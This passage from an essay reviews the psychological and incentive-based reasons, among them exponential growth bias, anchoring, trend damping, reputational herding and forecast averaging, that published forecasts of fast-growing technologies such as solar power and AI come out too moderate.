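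Levy and Tasoff tested 569 people from a panel meant to represent the American population. Participants had a week, could use a calculator, a spreadsheet or help from a friend, and earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. About a third still answered as if growth were linear, and only 4 per cent got every answer right. Neither education nor a graph of the growing sum, which some participants were shown, made a difference. The payments were small, and many people probably didn't bother to look for a calculator, so the survey measures what people do unprompted more than what they can do.

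People can also misjudge growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked participants in March 2020 to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The guesses rose almost in a straight line and understated the growth by 46 per cent. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. A forecaster who remembers a trend this way will start from a slope that is already too flat.

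### The flawed founding study

The 1975 experiment has serious defects that few people pointed out for decades. Hamann (2022) uses it in *On getting it right by being wrong* as a case study of how researchers keep citing flawed work. Teichman and Zamir summarise two of the objections, that the numbers did not follow an exponential function and that air pollution need not grow exponentially.

The first objection makes little difference to the result. The index values are powers of e (about 2.718), rounded to whole numbers. Continuing the exact powers gives about 22,000 after five more years, and continuing the average growth between the first and last values gives about 19,000. An answer below 2,500 is far too low whether the correct figure is 19,000, 22,000 or 25,000.

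The second objection, which is more damaging, is that participants could give low answers without misperceiving anything. They might have expected pollution to level off because factories run out of room or governments step in. In the experiment, their answers would look the same as those of people who failed to account for compounding. The IEA's solar projections and forecasts of AI test scores present the same difficulty, since a low number may reflect a belief about limits.

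Later experiments avoid this problem by stating the growth rate. Levy and Tasoff told participants that an asset grows by 10 per cent in every period, so participants had no reason to assume that growth would slow. The critique therefore does not account for the bias, but it may account for the very low values of b in the early work, where participants had to guess what kind of process they were looking at.

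### Falling quantities

Straight-line thinking makes people expect shrinking quantities to fall too far. Something that loses 10 per cent a year still has 35 per cent of its value after ten years, but a person who subtracts ten percentage points each year expects nothing to be left. Levy and Tasoff's model predicts this mistake, and they found it in their data. The errors may be smaller for falling quantities than for rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people misjudged falling series considerably less, and about a quarter of participants judged them correctly.

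Many technology trends are declines, such as those in the price of a solar panel or the cost of a calculation. A forecaster who ignored compounding would expect these costs to fall too far. If published forecasts have them falling too slowly, as flat solar projections might lead one to expect, exponential growth bias cannot be the reason.

The bias can also inflate forecasts of uneven growth. A quantity that gains 60 per cent one year and nothing the next grows by an average of 26.5 per cent a year. A person who adds instead of multiplying gets an average of 30 per cent.

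### Doubling times and charts

How growth is stated affects how well people judge it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested this on 459 students outside science and engineering in March 2020, during Switzerland's first lockdown. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Some read that cases grew by 26 per cent a day, and others that they doubled every three days, which is practically the same rate. Schonger and Sele asked them to estimate the number of cases after 30 days without using a calculator. The correct answer is about one million.

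| Question | Growth rate given | Doubling time given | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast spread | 15,000 | 256,000 | about 1 million |
| Cases after 30 days, slow spread | 5,000 | 15,000 | about 13,000 |
| Days until 1 million cases, fast spread | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The table shows median answers. For the fast spread, stating the doubling time raised k from about 0.4 to 0.8 and cut the share of students whose answers were too low from 90 to 67 per cent. Asking when cases would reach a million, instead of how many there would be, removed the bias from the median.

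Part of the improvement probably comes from easier arithmetic. Thirty days contain exactly ten doublings, or roughly a factor of a thousand, which some students will have known. The same mistake also looks smaller when the answer is a date. A student who is off by two doublings gets the number of cases wrong by a factor of four but the date wrong by only six days. Both points apply to technology forecasts. METR publishes its trend in time horizons as a doubling time, the more helpful form, yet the LEAP panel's median forecasts were still below the recent trend, so misjudged compounding is less likely to have been the cause.

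People also underestimate exponential growth when they see it in a chart. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but exponential curves too low. The error was smaller with a logarithmic axis, with data without noise, and among people with more mathematical knowledge. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each saw 20 charts of an epidemic. Their predictions were close to correct with logarithmic charts but much too low with linear ones, especially late in the epidemic. According to the editorial *Highlights in psychology*, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found that people using logarithmic axes made fewer mistakes when predicting what came next but more when describing what a chart showed.

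More data can make the problem worse. Wagenaar and Timmers found that people judged growth better from the three numbers 3, 20 and 148 than from a longer series with four more values in between. With fewer points, each step looks larger. Someone who follows a technology month by month may therefore judge its growth less accurately than someone who looks once every two years.

### Unjustified confidence and unhelpful tools

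People could avoid these errors by checking their answers if they knew they needed to. In a laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, paid students up to $25 for an accurate answer to a randomly chosen question and asked how much they would give up for the correct answer. Unaided students in the main comparison group earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth nearly $14 to them, but they offered only $5.70 for it. The students who misjudged growth most also overrated themselves most, so they saw the least reason to seek help.

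Other students received a spreadsheet and earned $11.47, 14 cents more than the students without one, which was not a significant difference. With only 36 students in that group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it shows that a spreadsheet alone doesn't solve the problem. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, explain why. They gave business students the same 14 household finance questions twice, first without a calculator and then with one. A calculator does the arithmetic but doesn't help someone who has set up the problem wrongly, and some of the questions combined several growth processes with different end dates. Students overestimated the accuracy of their unaided answers, yet they also offered too much for the calculator, with hardly any regard to whether it would help with a given question.

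Rewards do not seem to help either. Teichman and Zamir cite an experiment in which raising the top reward from $15 to $75 had no effect, and another in which prizes made participants slower but no more accurate.

Feedback works much better. When participants in one experiment predicted a growing series one step at a time and saw the right answer after each of 100 predictions, they became very accurate. When they had to predict two steps before seeing any answers, their errors were about ten times larger, though still small. Technology forecasters are in a far worse position, because someone who publishes a ten-year projection every autumn waits a decade for the first full answer.

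### Anchoring

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent for those who saw 10 and 45 per cent for those who saw 65. A 55-point difference in an obviously irrelevant number moved the median estimate by 20 points. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

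Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to compound growth. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8 gave a median answer of 512, and those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. Their explanation was that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upwards too little. The correct answer is 40,320, so even the higher median was about 18 times too low. The difficulty of multiplying in one's head therefore mattered more than the order of the numbers.

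In its basic form, anchoring has survived replication better than most findings in social psychology. The Many Labs project, published by Klein and colleagues in 2014, repeated 13 well-known effects in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants. Four of the tests were about anchoring, with questions such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, and the effects were larger than in the original study. The claim that people are also influenced by incidental numbers in their surroundings has held up less well. An earlier experiment had suggested that people would spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo found no such effect when they tested this again in 2020. A number reliably shifts people's answers only if it is part of the question or they bring it to mind themselves.

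Researchers disagree about why anchors pull estimates toward them. Epley and Gilovich argue that people who start from a number of their own, such as 1776 when asked what year George Washington became president, adjust it only until they reach a plausible answer, so they stop at the edge of the plausible range closest to where they started. Strack and Mussweiler think that a number supplied by an experimenter mainly brings to mind facts that agree with it. The first account seems more natural for technology forecasts, since nearly everyone starts from the latest figure.

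Anchoring on the latest figure would make forecasts of growth too low, but only to a limited degree. If people averaged the current level and the forecast they would otherwise have made, the result would be at least half that forecast. For a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year for five years, they would forecast 16.5 instead of 32, a k of about 0.8. Anchoring of the strength measured in laboratories could not by itself produce the IEA's 2010 solar projection, which was a twelfth of the outcome.

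Anchoring could produce some of the LEAP panel's forecasts. The superforecasters' median for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was 54 per cent of the way from the starting level to the trend, and their median for METR's time horizon was 41 per cent of the way. Both adjustments are smaller than the 64 per cent implied by the wheel-of-fortune experiment. But a panel that simply expected growth to slow would give the same numbers, so the forecasts don't show that anchoring was the cause.

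The AI 2025 survey comes closer to a test, because it showed respondents an outdated revenue figure that was about a quarter too low. If respondents had their own estimate of future revenue and the old figure pulled them away from it, they should have predicted unusually little growth from that figure. Instead, their median forecast implied growth slightly above the trend. They may have simply multiplied the old figure by a sensible growth factor, which would make their forecasts too low without any anchoring. If so, the old figure accounts for nearly half of the shortfall, measured in logarithms, and the remedy is to look up the latest number. Only an experiment that showed different starting figures to randomly chosen groups could settle the matter. Forecasts that changed in full proportion to the starting figure would suggest multiplication, while smaller changes would suggest an independent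 estimate with some anchoring.

### Flattened and steepened trends

When people extend a trend line on a chart by eye, they usually draw it too flat, whether it is rising or falling. Anchoring on the last point would explain this. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend damping*, tested that explanation against two others. One is that people adjust toward the average of the trends they have seen in the same experiment, and the other is that they have learned from experience that trends tend to fade.

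Harvey and Reimers found that people's forecasts made shallow trends steeper than the data, and did the same with series whose growth was already slowing. This was decisive evidence against the explanation that people start at the last point and adjust too little, because that would flatten every trend, however shallow.

People's forecasts also depended on what other series they had seen during the session, which fits the second explanation. But in a third experiment each participant saw just one series, and the forecasts showed the same flattening and steepening. These participants had no other trends to average, so they must have brought an idea of a normal trend with them. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people have adapted to the trends they usually encounter.

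This is shrinkage in the full sense of the first section's formula, with a reference rate r that is above zero. The three mechanisms leave different traces when one compares forecasts with a simple continuation of the trend:

| Mechanism | Faster growth than usual | Slower growth than usual | Exponential fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring compounding | Below trend | Slightly below trend | Below trend |
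| Anchoring on the latest value | Below trend | Below trend | Above trend |
| Shrinkage toward a usual growth rate | Below trend | Above trend | Above trend |

Fast growth alone, in the first column, cannot distinguish between the explanations, so a collection of forecasts about solar power and AI reveals little about the psychology behind them. The middle column is the most useful, because only shrinkage makes people expect more growth from a slow-growing technology than its record suggests.

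Some forecasts in earlier sections look two-sided in this way. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too little from language models and too much from hydrogen and air capture. But comparing forecasts with outcomes can make even unbiased forecasts look two-sided. A proper test would compare forecasts with earlier trends, for slow technologies as well as fast ones, but air capture had hardly any earlier trend.

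If the reference rate comes from experience, it should differ between people. An analyst who has always worked on electricity demand, which grows by a few per cent a year, will think of normal growth as slower than a chip designer does. AI experts gave higher forecasts than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, which fits this explanation, though they also knew more about recent results. Damped-trend formulas have worked well on thousands of business series, which suggests that people who flatten steep lines have learned a habit that suits most of the series they meet, and go wrong when they apply it to an unusual one.

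### Answers that drift toward a default

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, offer a reason why some people shrink more than others. They gave participants problems about risky choices, probabilities and the economy, and after each answer asked how sure participants were that it was close to the best one they could have given. People who were unsure responded less to the facts of the problem. Their answers drifted toward something in the middle:

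answer = λ · correct answer + (1 − λ) · default

where λ is smaller for people who are less sure. With a default of 50 per cent and λ at one half, a correct probability of 90 per cent becomes 70, and a correct probability of 10 per cent becomes 30. The same person looks too pessimistic about likely events and too optimistic about unlikely ones. Making a problem more complicated strengthened the drift. The default could also move. When Enke and Graeber described a problem with ten possible states instead of two, which makes any single state seem less likely, unsure participants gave lower answers.

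This doubt is about one's own reasoning, which is separate from doubt about the world. A person can be certain that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads while having no idea how it will land. In the previous section, the best weight on an observed growth rate depended on the noise in the data. Here the noise is in the forecaster's reasoning, and by the same arithmetic, forecasters should rely less on an answer they do not trust. Such compression can be the best an unsure person can do, but it is still a loss, because someone who worked the problem through would not need it.

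A forecaster of AI progress has plenty to be unsure about in this sense, since it isn't obvious what a rise from 2 to 19 per cent on a test implies for next year, or whether to reason in percentage points at all. Enke and Graeber's result predicts that the least confident forecasters will have the lowest k on fast trends and will also overestimate slow ones. It doesn't establish what the default is for a growth rate. A probability scale has an obvious middle, but for revenue or a time horizon the default might be no change, a repeat of last year's increase in dollars, or the growth of an ordinary business, and each gives a different forecast.

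### Professionals with spreadsheets

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, who worked quickly and often without tools. Training helps somewhat. In a study of German economics students that Teichman and Zamir describe, those who had taken relevant courses still misjudged compound growth, but less than other students did. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a systematic review, notes that the bias appears even among people with advanced education in mathematics.

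Professional forecasters, however, rarely have to calculate compound growth in their heads. The IEA extended the solar trend correctly in 2016 and rejected the result only because it doubted that the world could build so much. Many respondents to the AI 2025 survey also said they multiplied by a yearly factor. Exponential growth bias may still affect professionals indirectly, by making a correctly calculated figure look absurd. That is a much weaker claim than the one the experiments support about the public.

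Anchoring also affects professionals. In 1987 Northcraft and Neale gave estate agents different asking prices for a real house, then had them inspect and value it. Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that the agents' valuations moved 41 per cent as much as the asking price, compared with 48 per cent for business students, and that the agents denied the price had influenced them. Part of this movement was reasonable, because an asking price contains some information about a house.

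The evidence on economic forecasters is disputed. Campbell and Sharpe (2009) found that the average of professional forecasts of monthly American economic statistics was too close to the figures for recent months. Hess and Orbe (2013) replied that this apparent anchoring was a statistical artefact, because the forecasters knew things that the test left out. Correcting the forecasts for the supposed bias did not improve them. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) found that individual professional forecasters typically overreact to news, which is the opposite of adjusting too little.

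Share analysts provide the closest parallel to technology forecasting, because they have ample tools and predict compound growth several years ahead for both fast- and slow-growing companies. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) compared analysts' long-term forecasts of company earnings with what followed. Fast growth hardly persisted, and the forecasts were too optimistic. Analysts may be optimistic partly because their firms want business from the companies they cover, but demand planners, who have no such clients, also lean towards optimism. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts in four supply-chain companies, where planners could override the figures their software produced. Planners moved forecasts in the wrong direction more often when they raised them than when they lowered them. The cause of overly moderate forecasts for solar power and AI is therefore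 not a habit that all professional forecasters share.

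## Reputation, incentives and cautious numbers

A forecaster can correctly identify a fast trend, expect it to continue and still publish a lower number. The usual explanation is that being wrong alone damages a career more than being wrong along with everyone else. John Maynard Keynes made a similar point about investors in 1936, writing that it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally.

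Suppose a forecaster privately expects growth at a rate B and publishes a rate F. Reputation explains the caution only if F is below B because of what other people will think. A forecaster who believes in moderate growth publishes F equal to B. The slope test and the revision test cannot separate these cases, because both use only the published number. To separate them, someone has to observe B, or change the incentives and see whether F moves.

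### Agreeing with an earlier forecast

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how managers who care about their reputations can copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. Their model is easy to apply to forecasting. Two people predict, one after the other, whether growth will be fast or slow. Each is either good or bad at forecasting, and neither knows which. Employers see both predictions and the outcome, then revise their opinion of each forecaster.

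The model also assumes that able forecasters tend to have the same evidence, so the same surprises mislead them, while poor forecasters' evidence is only noise. Suppose half of all forecasters are able, and fast and slow growth are equally likely. An able forecaster's evidence points the right way four times in five, and a poor forecaster's does so half the time. Two able forecasters always have the same evidence. The earlier forecaster has predicted slow growth, but the later one's evidence points to fast growth. The table gives the probability that employers will then assign to the later forecaster being able, if they believe both predictions are honest.

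| Later forecaster's prediction | Growth is slow | Growth is fast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (agrees) | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Fast (disagrees) | 13% | 53% | 33% |

Employers put the chance that a forecaster is good at 13 per cent if only that forecaster was wrong, and at 46 per cent if both forecasters were. Their estimate is also lower for a forecaster who was right alone than for one who was right along with the other, because a disagreement proves that at least one of the two is poor. The later forecaster therefore agrees with the earlier one. Employers who expect this learn nothing from the agreement and keep their estimate at 50 per cent, which is still higher than the 33 per cent that a dissenter can expect.

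Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required this correlation between able forecasters. Without it, agreeing and disagreeing both give an average of 45 per cent in the example. But Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that the two averages are equal only because the starting odds are even. If slow growth has a 60 per cent chance at the start, agreeing gives 48 per cent and disagreeing 42, even with independent evidence. The later forecaster isn't lying, since slow growth is more likely. But employers never hear of the conflicting evidence, which would lower their probability of slow growth from 74 to 60 per cent.

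Herding of this kind makes forecasts more alike, but not necessarily more cautious. If the earlier forecaster had predicted fast growth, the later one would have copied that instead. The model explains low forecasts for technology only where the first prominent forecast was low.

### Shading toward what everyone expects

Reputation can also matter when everyone publishes at once. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, started from a growth rate r that everybody regards as normal. True rates vary around r with variance T. Each forecaster also has private evidence pointing to a rate s, with an error of variance S. The honest forecast is then

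r + w(s − r), where w = T / (T + S)

This is the same formula as for the best weight on a noisy trend, so an honest forecast is already moderate.

Suppose r is 0.10, T and S are equal, and the evidence points to 0.50. The honest forecast is 0.30. An audience that trusts the forecaster can work backwards from 0.30 to the evidence of 0.50. It will later judge the forecaster's talent by how close that evidence came to the outcome, and the outcome will on average be 0.30. The forecaster would therefore rather seem to have had evidence of 0.30, and can create that impression by publishing 0.20. In general, the shaded forecast is

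r + w²(s − r)

so the forecaster applies the discount for noise twice.

Shading a forecast only works if the audience takes it at face value. If people expect shading, they correct for it, and the forecaster has a reason to shade again. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that exact, fully informative forecasts cannot last under these conditions. A cruder message can, such as whether growth will be above or below normal. If the standard deviation of true rates is 0.20, the above-normal message amounts to a forecast of 0.21. Forecasters who privately expect 0.30 and 0.11 would both publish 0.21. These forecasts are right on average and pass the slope test, but they explain only 64 per cent as much of the variation in growth as honest ones would.

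The normal rate r is the rate the audience already expects, which can be fast. Chip engineers in the 1990s generally expected Moore's law to continue. Someone who privately doubted this would have had a reputational reason to publish a forecast closer to the trend.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's result also depends on forecasters not knowing how good they are. Good forecasters have better evidence and give it more weight, so their honest forecasts are further from the normal rate. A forecaster who knows their own ability can therefore try to look talented by exaggerating that difference.

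### Contests push the other way

Many forecasters compete for a prize or for press coverage that goes only to whoever comes closest. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of such a contest, so many forecasters enter that some are always exactly right, and they share the prize. An entrant's expected winnings are the chance of being right divided by the number of rivals who would also be right.

The honest forecast is at the top of the entrant's own bell curve, where the curve is flat, so moving slightly away from it costs almost nothing. Moving away from the normal rate thins out the rivals immediately, because all of them give that rate some weight. So every entrant exaggerates, until the rivals have spread out enough to remove the advantage. With R = T/S, the weight on private evidence settles at

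C = (√(R² + 4R) − R) / 2

which is always above w. The table compares the three forecasts for someone whose evidence points to a rate of 0.50. The last column gives the slope in a regression of outcomes on forecasts.

| Forecast | Weight on own evidence | Growth per year | Multiple after 10 years | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 35% | 20 | 1 |
| Shaded for a trusting audience | 0.25 | 22% | 7 | 2 |
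| Winner-takes-all contest | 0.62 | 42% | 32 | 0.8 |

Forecasters with the same belief can thus publish forecasts that differ by a factor of more than four after ten years. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) combined the two motives, reputation and winning a forecasting contest, in one model. Forecasters are cautious if reputation matters more to them and exaggerate if the contest matters more. They report what they believe only at one exact balance between the two.

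### Analysts and economic forecasters

The best evidence of a penalty for standing out comes from share analysts. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, compared analysts' earnings forecasts with what happened to their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and also after bold forecasts, even when accuracy was the same. Marinovic and colleagues review other evidence that experienced analysts herd less.

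This shows that young analysts have a reason to hide bold views, but not that they do hide them. Employers may also have had a fair reason for the dismissals. A beginner's record is short, so boldness could be a sign of poor judgement that the record doesn't yet reveal.

Age has a similar effect among economists. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, examined the yearly survey in which *Business Week* published economists' forecasts under their names. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, forecasts of economic growth were 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus for every ten years of experience, when growth itself was often only 2 or 3 per cent. Forecasts also became less accurate with age, so the older economists were probably exaggerating or overconfident. If they had just been more willing to state sound beliefs that younger economists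 hid, their forecasts should have been more accurate.

Publicity gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, because an unusual forecast can make their career if it is right and does them little harm if it is wrong. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, note that the press celebrates the winner of a forecasting survey but has little reason to name the loser, since losers might stop taking part. When Lawrence Meyer was nominated to the board of the US Federal Reserve in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his firm had twice produced the top forecast in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*.

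Laster and colleagues tested this with 1,197 forecasts of American growth that 129 firms gave the newsletter between 1976 and 1995. As they predicted, independent forecasters, who have to advertise themselves, strayed furthest from the consensus, while banks and industrial companies, which use forecasts for their own planning, stayed closest. But these types of firm differ in other ways too, and independents may simply have more unusual opinions. Only one of the 38 firms with long records beat the consensus over the whole period, so straying generally made forecasts less accurate.

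Marinovic and colleagues estimated the balance of the two motives from 1,318 *Business Week* forecasts for 1972–2004. The economists gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that would have been honest given its quality. The spreads and correlation in the same data imply a slope of about 0.5, so the forecasts were too spread out rather than too compressed. They were also too low, averaging 2.7 per cent growth against an actual 3.2 per cent. The estimate rests on only 33 outcomes and treats the years as independent. Overconfidence would also produce the same pattern as a contest.

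Employers can also reward forecasts that lean in a particular direction. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) found that among equally accurate analysts, optimists were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering shares that their own firm had helped to sell. Share prices depend on expected growth, so these analysts had a career reason to publish growth forecasts that were too high.

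### Who gains from a low technology forecast

An official body that forecasts fast growth risks being blamed if the growth doesn't happen. The IEA's members are governments, mostly of countries that import oil. If it had forecast a solar boom that never came, they could have blamed it for too little investment in other fuels. A forecast that was too low mainly annoyed the solar industry. This might have led the IEA to favour low numbers, which is a separate issue from its defence that its scenarios are not predictions.

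Reputational herding explains the solar projections less well. A forecaster can only herd if there is a consensus to follow, and the IEA's outlook was itself the figure that others quoted. By 2017, when Hoekstra's graph was circulating widely, the low numbers were embarrassing the agency in public, yet it still projected flat installations in 2025 and 2026. Either the agency cared much more about other critics, or it believed the reasons it had openly given in 2016.

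Other official forecasts were too high, and the agencies that made them had an incentive to forecast high. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and it anticipated 1,000 reactors. The Department of Energy's forecast of 1.2 million electric cars supported a goal the president had set. An agency's mission probably affects its forecasts more than general official caution does.

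Companies' interests depend on what they sell. OPEC, whose members sell oil, made a very low first forecast for electric cars. A firm selling a new technology wants customers and investors to expect a large market, and so does a consultancy selling reports about that market. Ito found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned toward whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Laster and colleagues, who cite Ito's work, looked for the same tendency in growth forecasts and did not find it, though growth affects most employers in much the same way.

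AI companies' leaders were slightly too optimistic about what AI would soon be able to do, but the companies' reported revenue plans were cautious. This difference fits their incentives well, because bold predictions about technology attract money and staff, while investors punish a company that misses its revenue plan. However, a sensible finance department would plan cautiously even if it gave no thought to reputation, because it is easier to spend unexpected income than to cover a shortfall.

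### Signed and anonymous forecasts

Anonymous surveys may show what forecasters privately believe. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs one for professional economic forecasters and identifies them in the data only by code number. If putting their names to forecasts makes people cautious, their anonymous forecasts should be bolder than their signed ones.

In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Stark (1997) repeated Lamont's test on this survey and got contradictory results. Stark suggested that a difference in method between the surveys could explain this. Anonymity is an obvious candidate, since an older economist cannot win publicity with a forecast that nobody can trace. But Ottaviani and Sørensen took Stark's analysis as a sign that forecasters have similar incentives in both kinds of survey.

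Marinovic and colleagues found that anonymous forecasts were more spread out than signed ones. This would be expected if signatures discouraged bold views, but the researchers suggest that the anonymous forecasters may have been exaggerating more. People in the industry also told them that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have prepared for publication, in which case the anonymous number is no closer to the forecaster's private belief than the signed one.

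### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Another approach is to pay for accuracy in a way that makes honesty the best policy. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The standard example for probabilities is the quadratic or Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecaster who believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is

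p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when f equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 80 per cent but says 60 to be safe raises the expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.20.

Some scoring rules that look reasonable reward exaggeration. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes an event is 80 per cent likely has an expected penalty of 0.32 for saying 80 per cent and only 0.20 for saying 100.

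In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, shading also disappears if the audience commits in advance to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors. Forecasters have an incentive to shade because the audience tries to infer their talent from everything it can see, and a fixed rule prevents this.

A proper score removes the incentive only if nothing else matters to the forecaster. Suppose that straying from a consensus c also costs λ(f − c)², where λ measures how much the forecaster cares about fitting in. The best report is then

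f = (p + λc) / (1 + λ)

With a belief of 80 per cent, a consensus of 40 and a λ of one quarter, the forecaster reports 72. Small departures from honesty barely worsen the expected quadratic score, so even a mild wish to fit in moves the forecast towards the consensus. Prizes for rank cause the opposite problem, exaggeration, because they turn a proper score back into a contest. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey competed for places on a leaderboard, and the slope of about 0.7 for their benchmark forecasts is what a contest would produce, though four benchmarks are too few to tell.

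### Low forecasts without a reputation to protect

Several groups forecast too little AI progress even though they had money or a score at stake. Hypermind rewarded forecasters for stating their real probabilities, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament could earn rewards for accuracy. AI Impacts does not publish who gave which answer, so the researchers whose forecast for when AI would solve a major mathematical problem was decades too late did not have their public reputations at stake.

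Fast progress alone could have made these honest forecasts too low. The LEAP superforecasters' forecasts are more informative because they can be compared with the trend at the time. These forecasters could win prizes for accuracy, yet their forecasts for revenue and METR's time horizon came to only 0.6 to 0.7 of the trend. Reputation therefore cannot fully explain moderate forecasts, unless the prizes were too small to matter to the forecasters.

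Reputation might still have indirectly influenced people who forecast for a score, because they read published forecasts. If experts had lowered those forecasts for the sake of their careers, even an honest forecaster who read them would have started from figures that were too low. This is less likely for AI benchmarks, where forecasters mostly worked from past scores, than for solar power, where the IEA's projections were a standard starting point.

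Some of the boldest AI forecasts were published under the forecasters' own names. Steinhardt signed the July 2022 benchmark forecasts, which came closer on MMLU than those of Hypermind's paid forecasters, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues signed *AI 2027*. Signing evidently did not make these forecasters cautious, though people with striking views may be the most willing to publish under their own names. A bold forecast can also be professionally safer than a cautious one for a small organisation that needs attention, as it can for the independent economists in *Blue Chip*.

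## How combining forecasts produces moderate numbers

Expert panels and forecasting sites usually publish one number for the group. The way they calculate it can make it more moderate than the group's combined evidence warrants. Unlike herding, this doesn't require anyone to hide a view, and it can happen even when every member is well calibrated.

Suppose an event is as likely as not to begin with. Five people each find a different, independent piece of evidence, and each concludes that the event has a 70 per cent chance. Their average is 70 per cent. But a chance of 70 per cent means odds of 7 to 3, so each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone who had all five pieces would multiply them five times:

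(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69

Odds of 69 to 1 are a probability of about 98.6 per cent. If the five had all read the same article instead, the right answer would still be 70 per cent. The five forecasts are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone how confident the group should be.

### Why averages of good forecasts are too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that averaging two or more different calibrated forecasts, with any positive weights, produces a forecast that is uncalibrated and not sharp enough.

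If two forecasters each receive an independent signal that points the right way 70 per cent of the time, each will forecast either 70 or 30 per cent, and both will be perfectly calibrated. The two signals are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. When both forecasters say 70 per cent, the event therefore happens 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84 per cent of the time, but their average forecast is 70 per cent.

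The result carries over to the slope test. A calibrated forecast has a covariance with the outcome equal to its own variance. It follows that a regression of outcomes on the average forecast has the slope

β = (average variance of the members' forecasts) / (variance of the average forecast)

Averaging cancels some of the variation between members, so the denominator is smaller and β is above 1. If n members' forecasts vary equally and every pair has a correlation of c across questions, then

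β = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

| Correlation between members' forecasts | Slope with 5 members | Slope with 50 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

A panel can therefore fail the slope test badly even when each member would pass it. The effect is large only when members disagree a lot from question to question because they know different things. People who forecast AI benchmarks mostly look at the same published scores, so the effect is probably small for them, near the bottom of the table.

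*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extends the theorem from probabilities to forecasts of any quantity, such as economic output, and explains it in terms of information. The more a calibrated forecaster knows, the more their forecasts vary from case to case. A forecast that used everyone's knowledge would therefore vary at least as much as those of the group member whose forecasts vary most. An average of the group's forecasts never varies more than that member's, so it tends to be too moderate, and medians have much the same problem.

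### Extremizing

Forecasters often correct for this by extremizing, which means moving the combined probability away from the middle. A common method averages the members' log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor d:

Lo(p̂) = d · average of Lo(pᵢ)

In the example of the five people, d = 5 gives the correct 98.6 per cent. In practice people's evidence overlaps, so d is much smaller. Neyman and Roughgarden proposed √3 (about 1.73), which turns 70 per cent into 81 per cent.

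In 2014 Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing. The first is that people have different information. If everyone says 60 per cent on different grounds, someone who knew this would have "a right to much higher confidence" (quoted in Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, 2017). The second is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent. When the right answer is 97 per cent, a careless forecaster can be at most three points too high but may be 40 points too low, so random errors pull the average toward the middle. Taking the median largely avoids this pull, but it doesn't combine the forecasters' different information.

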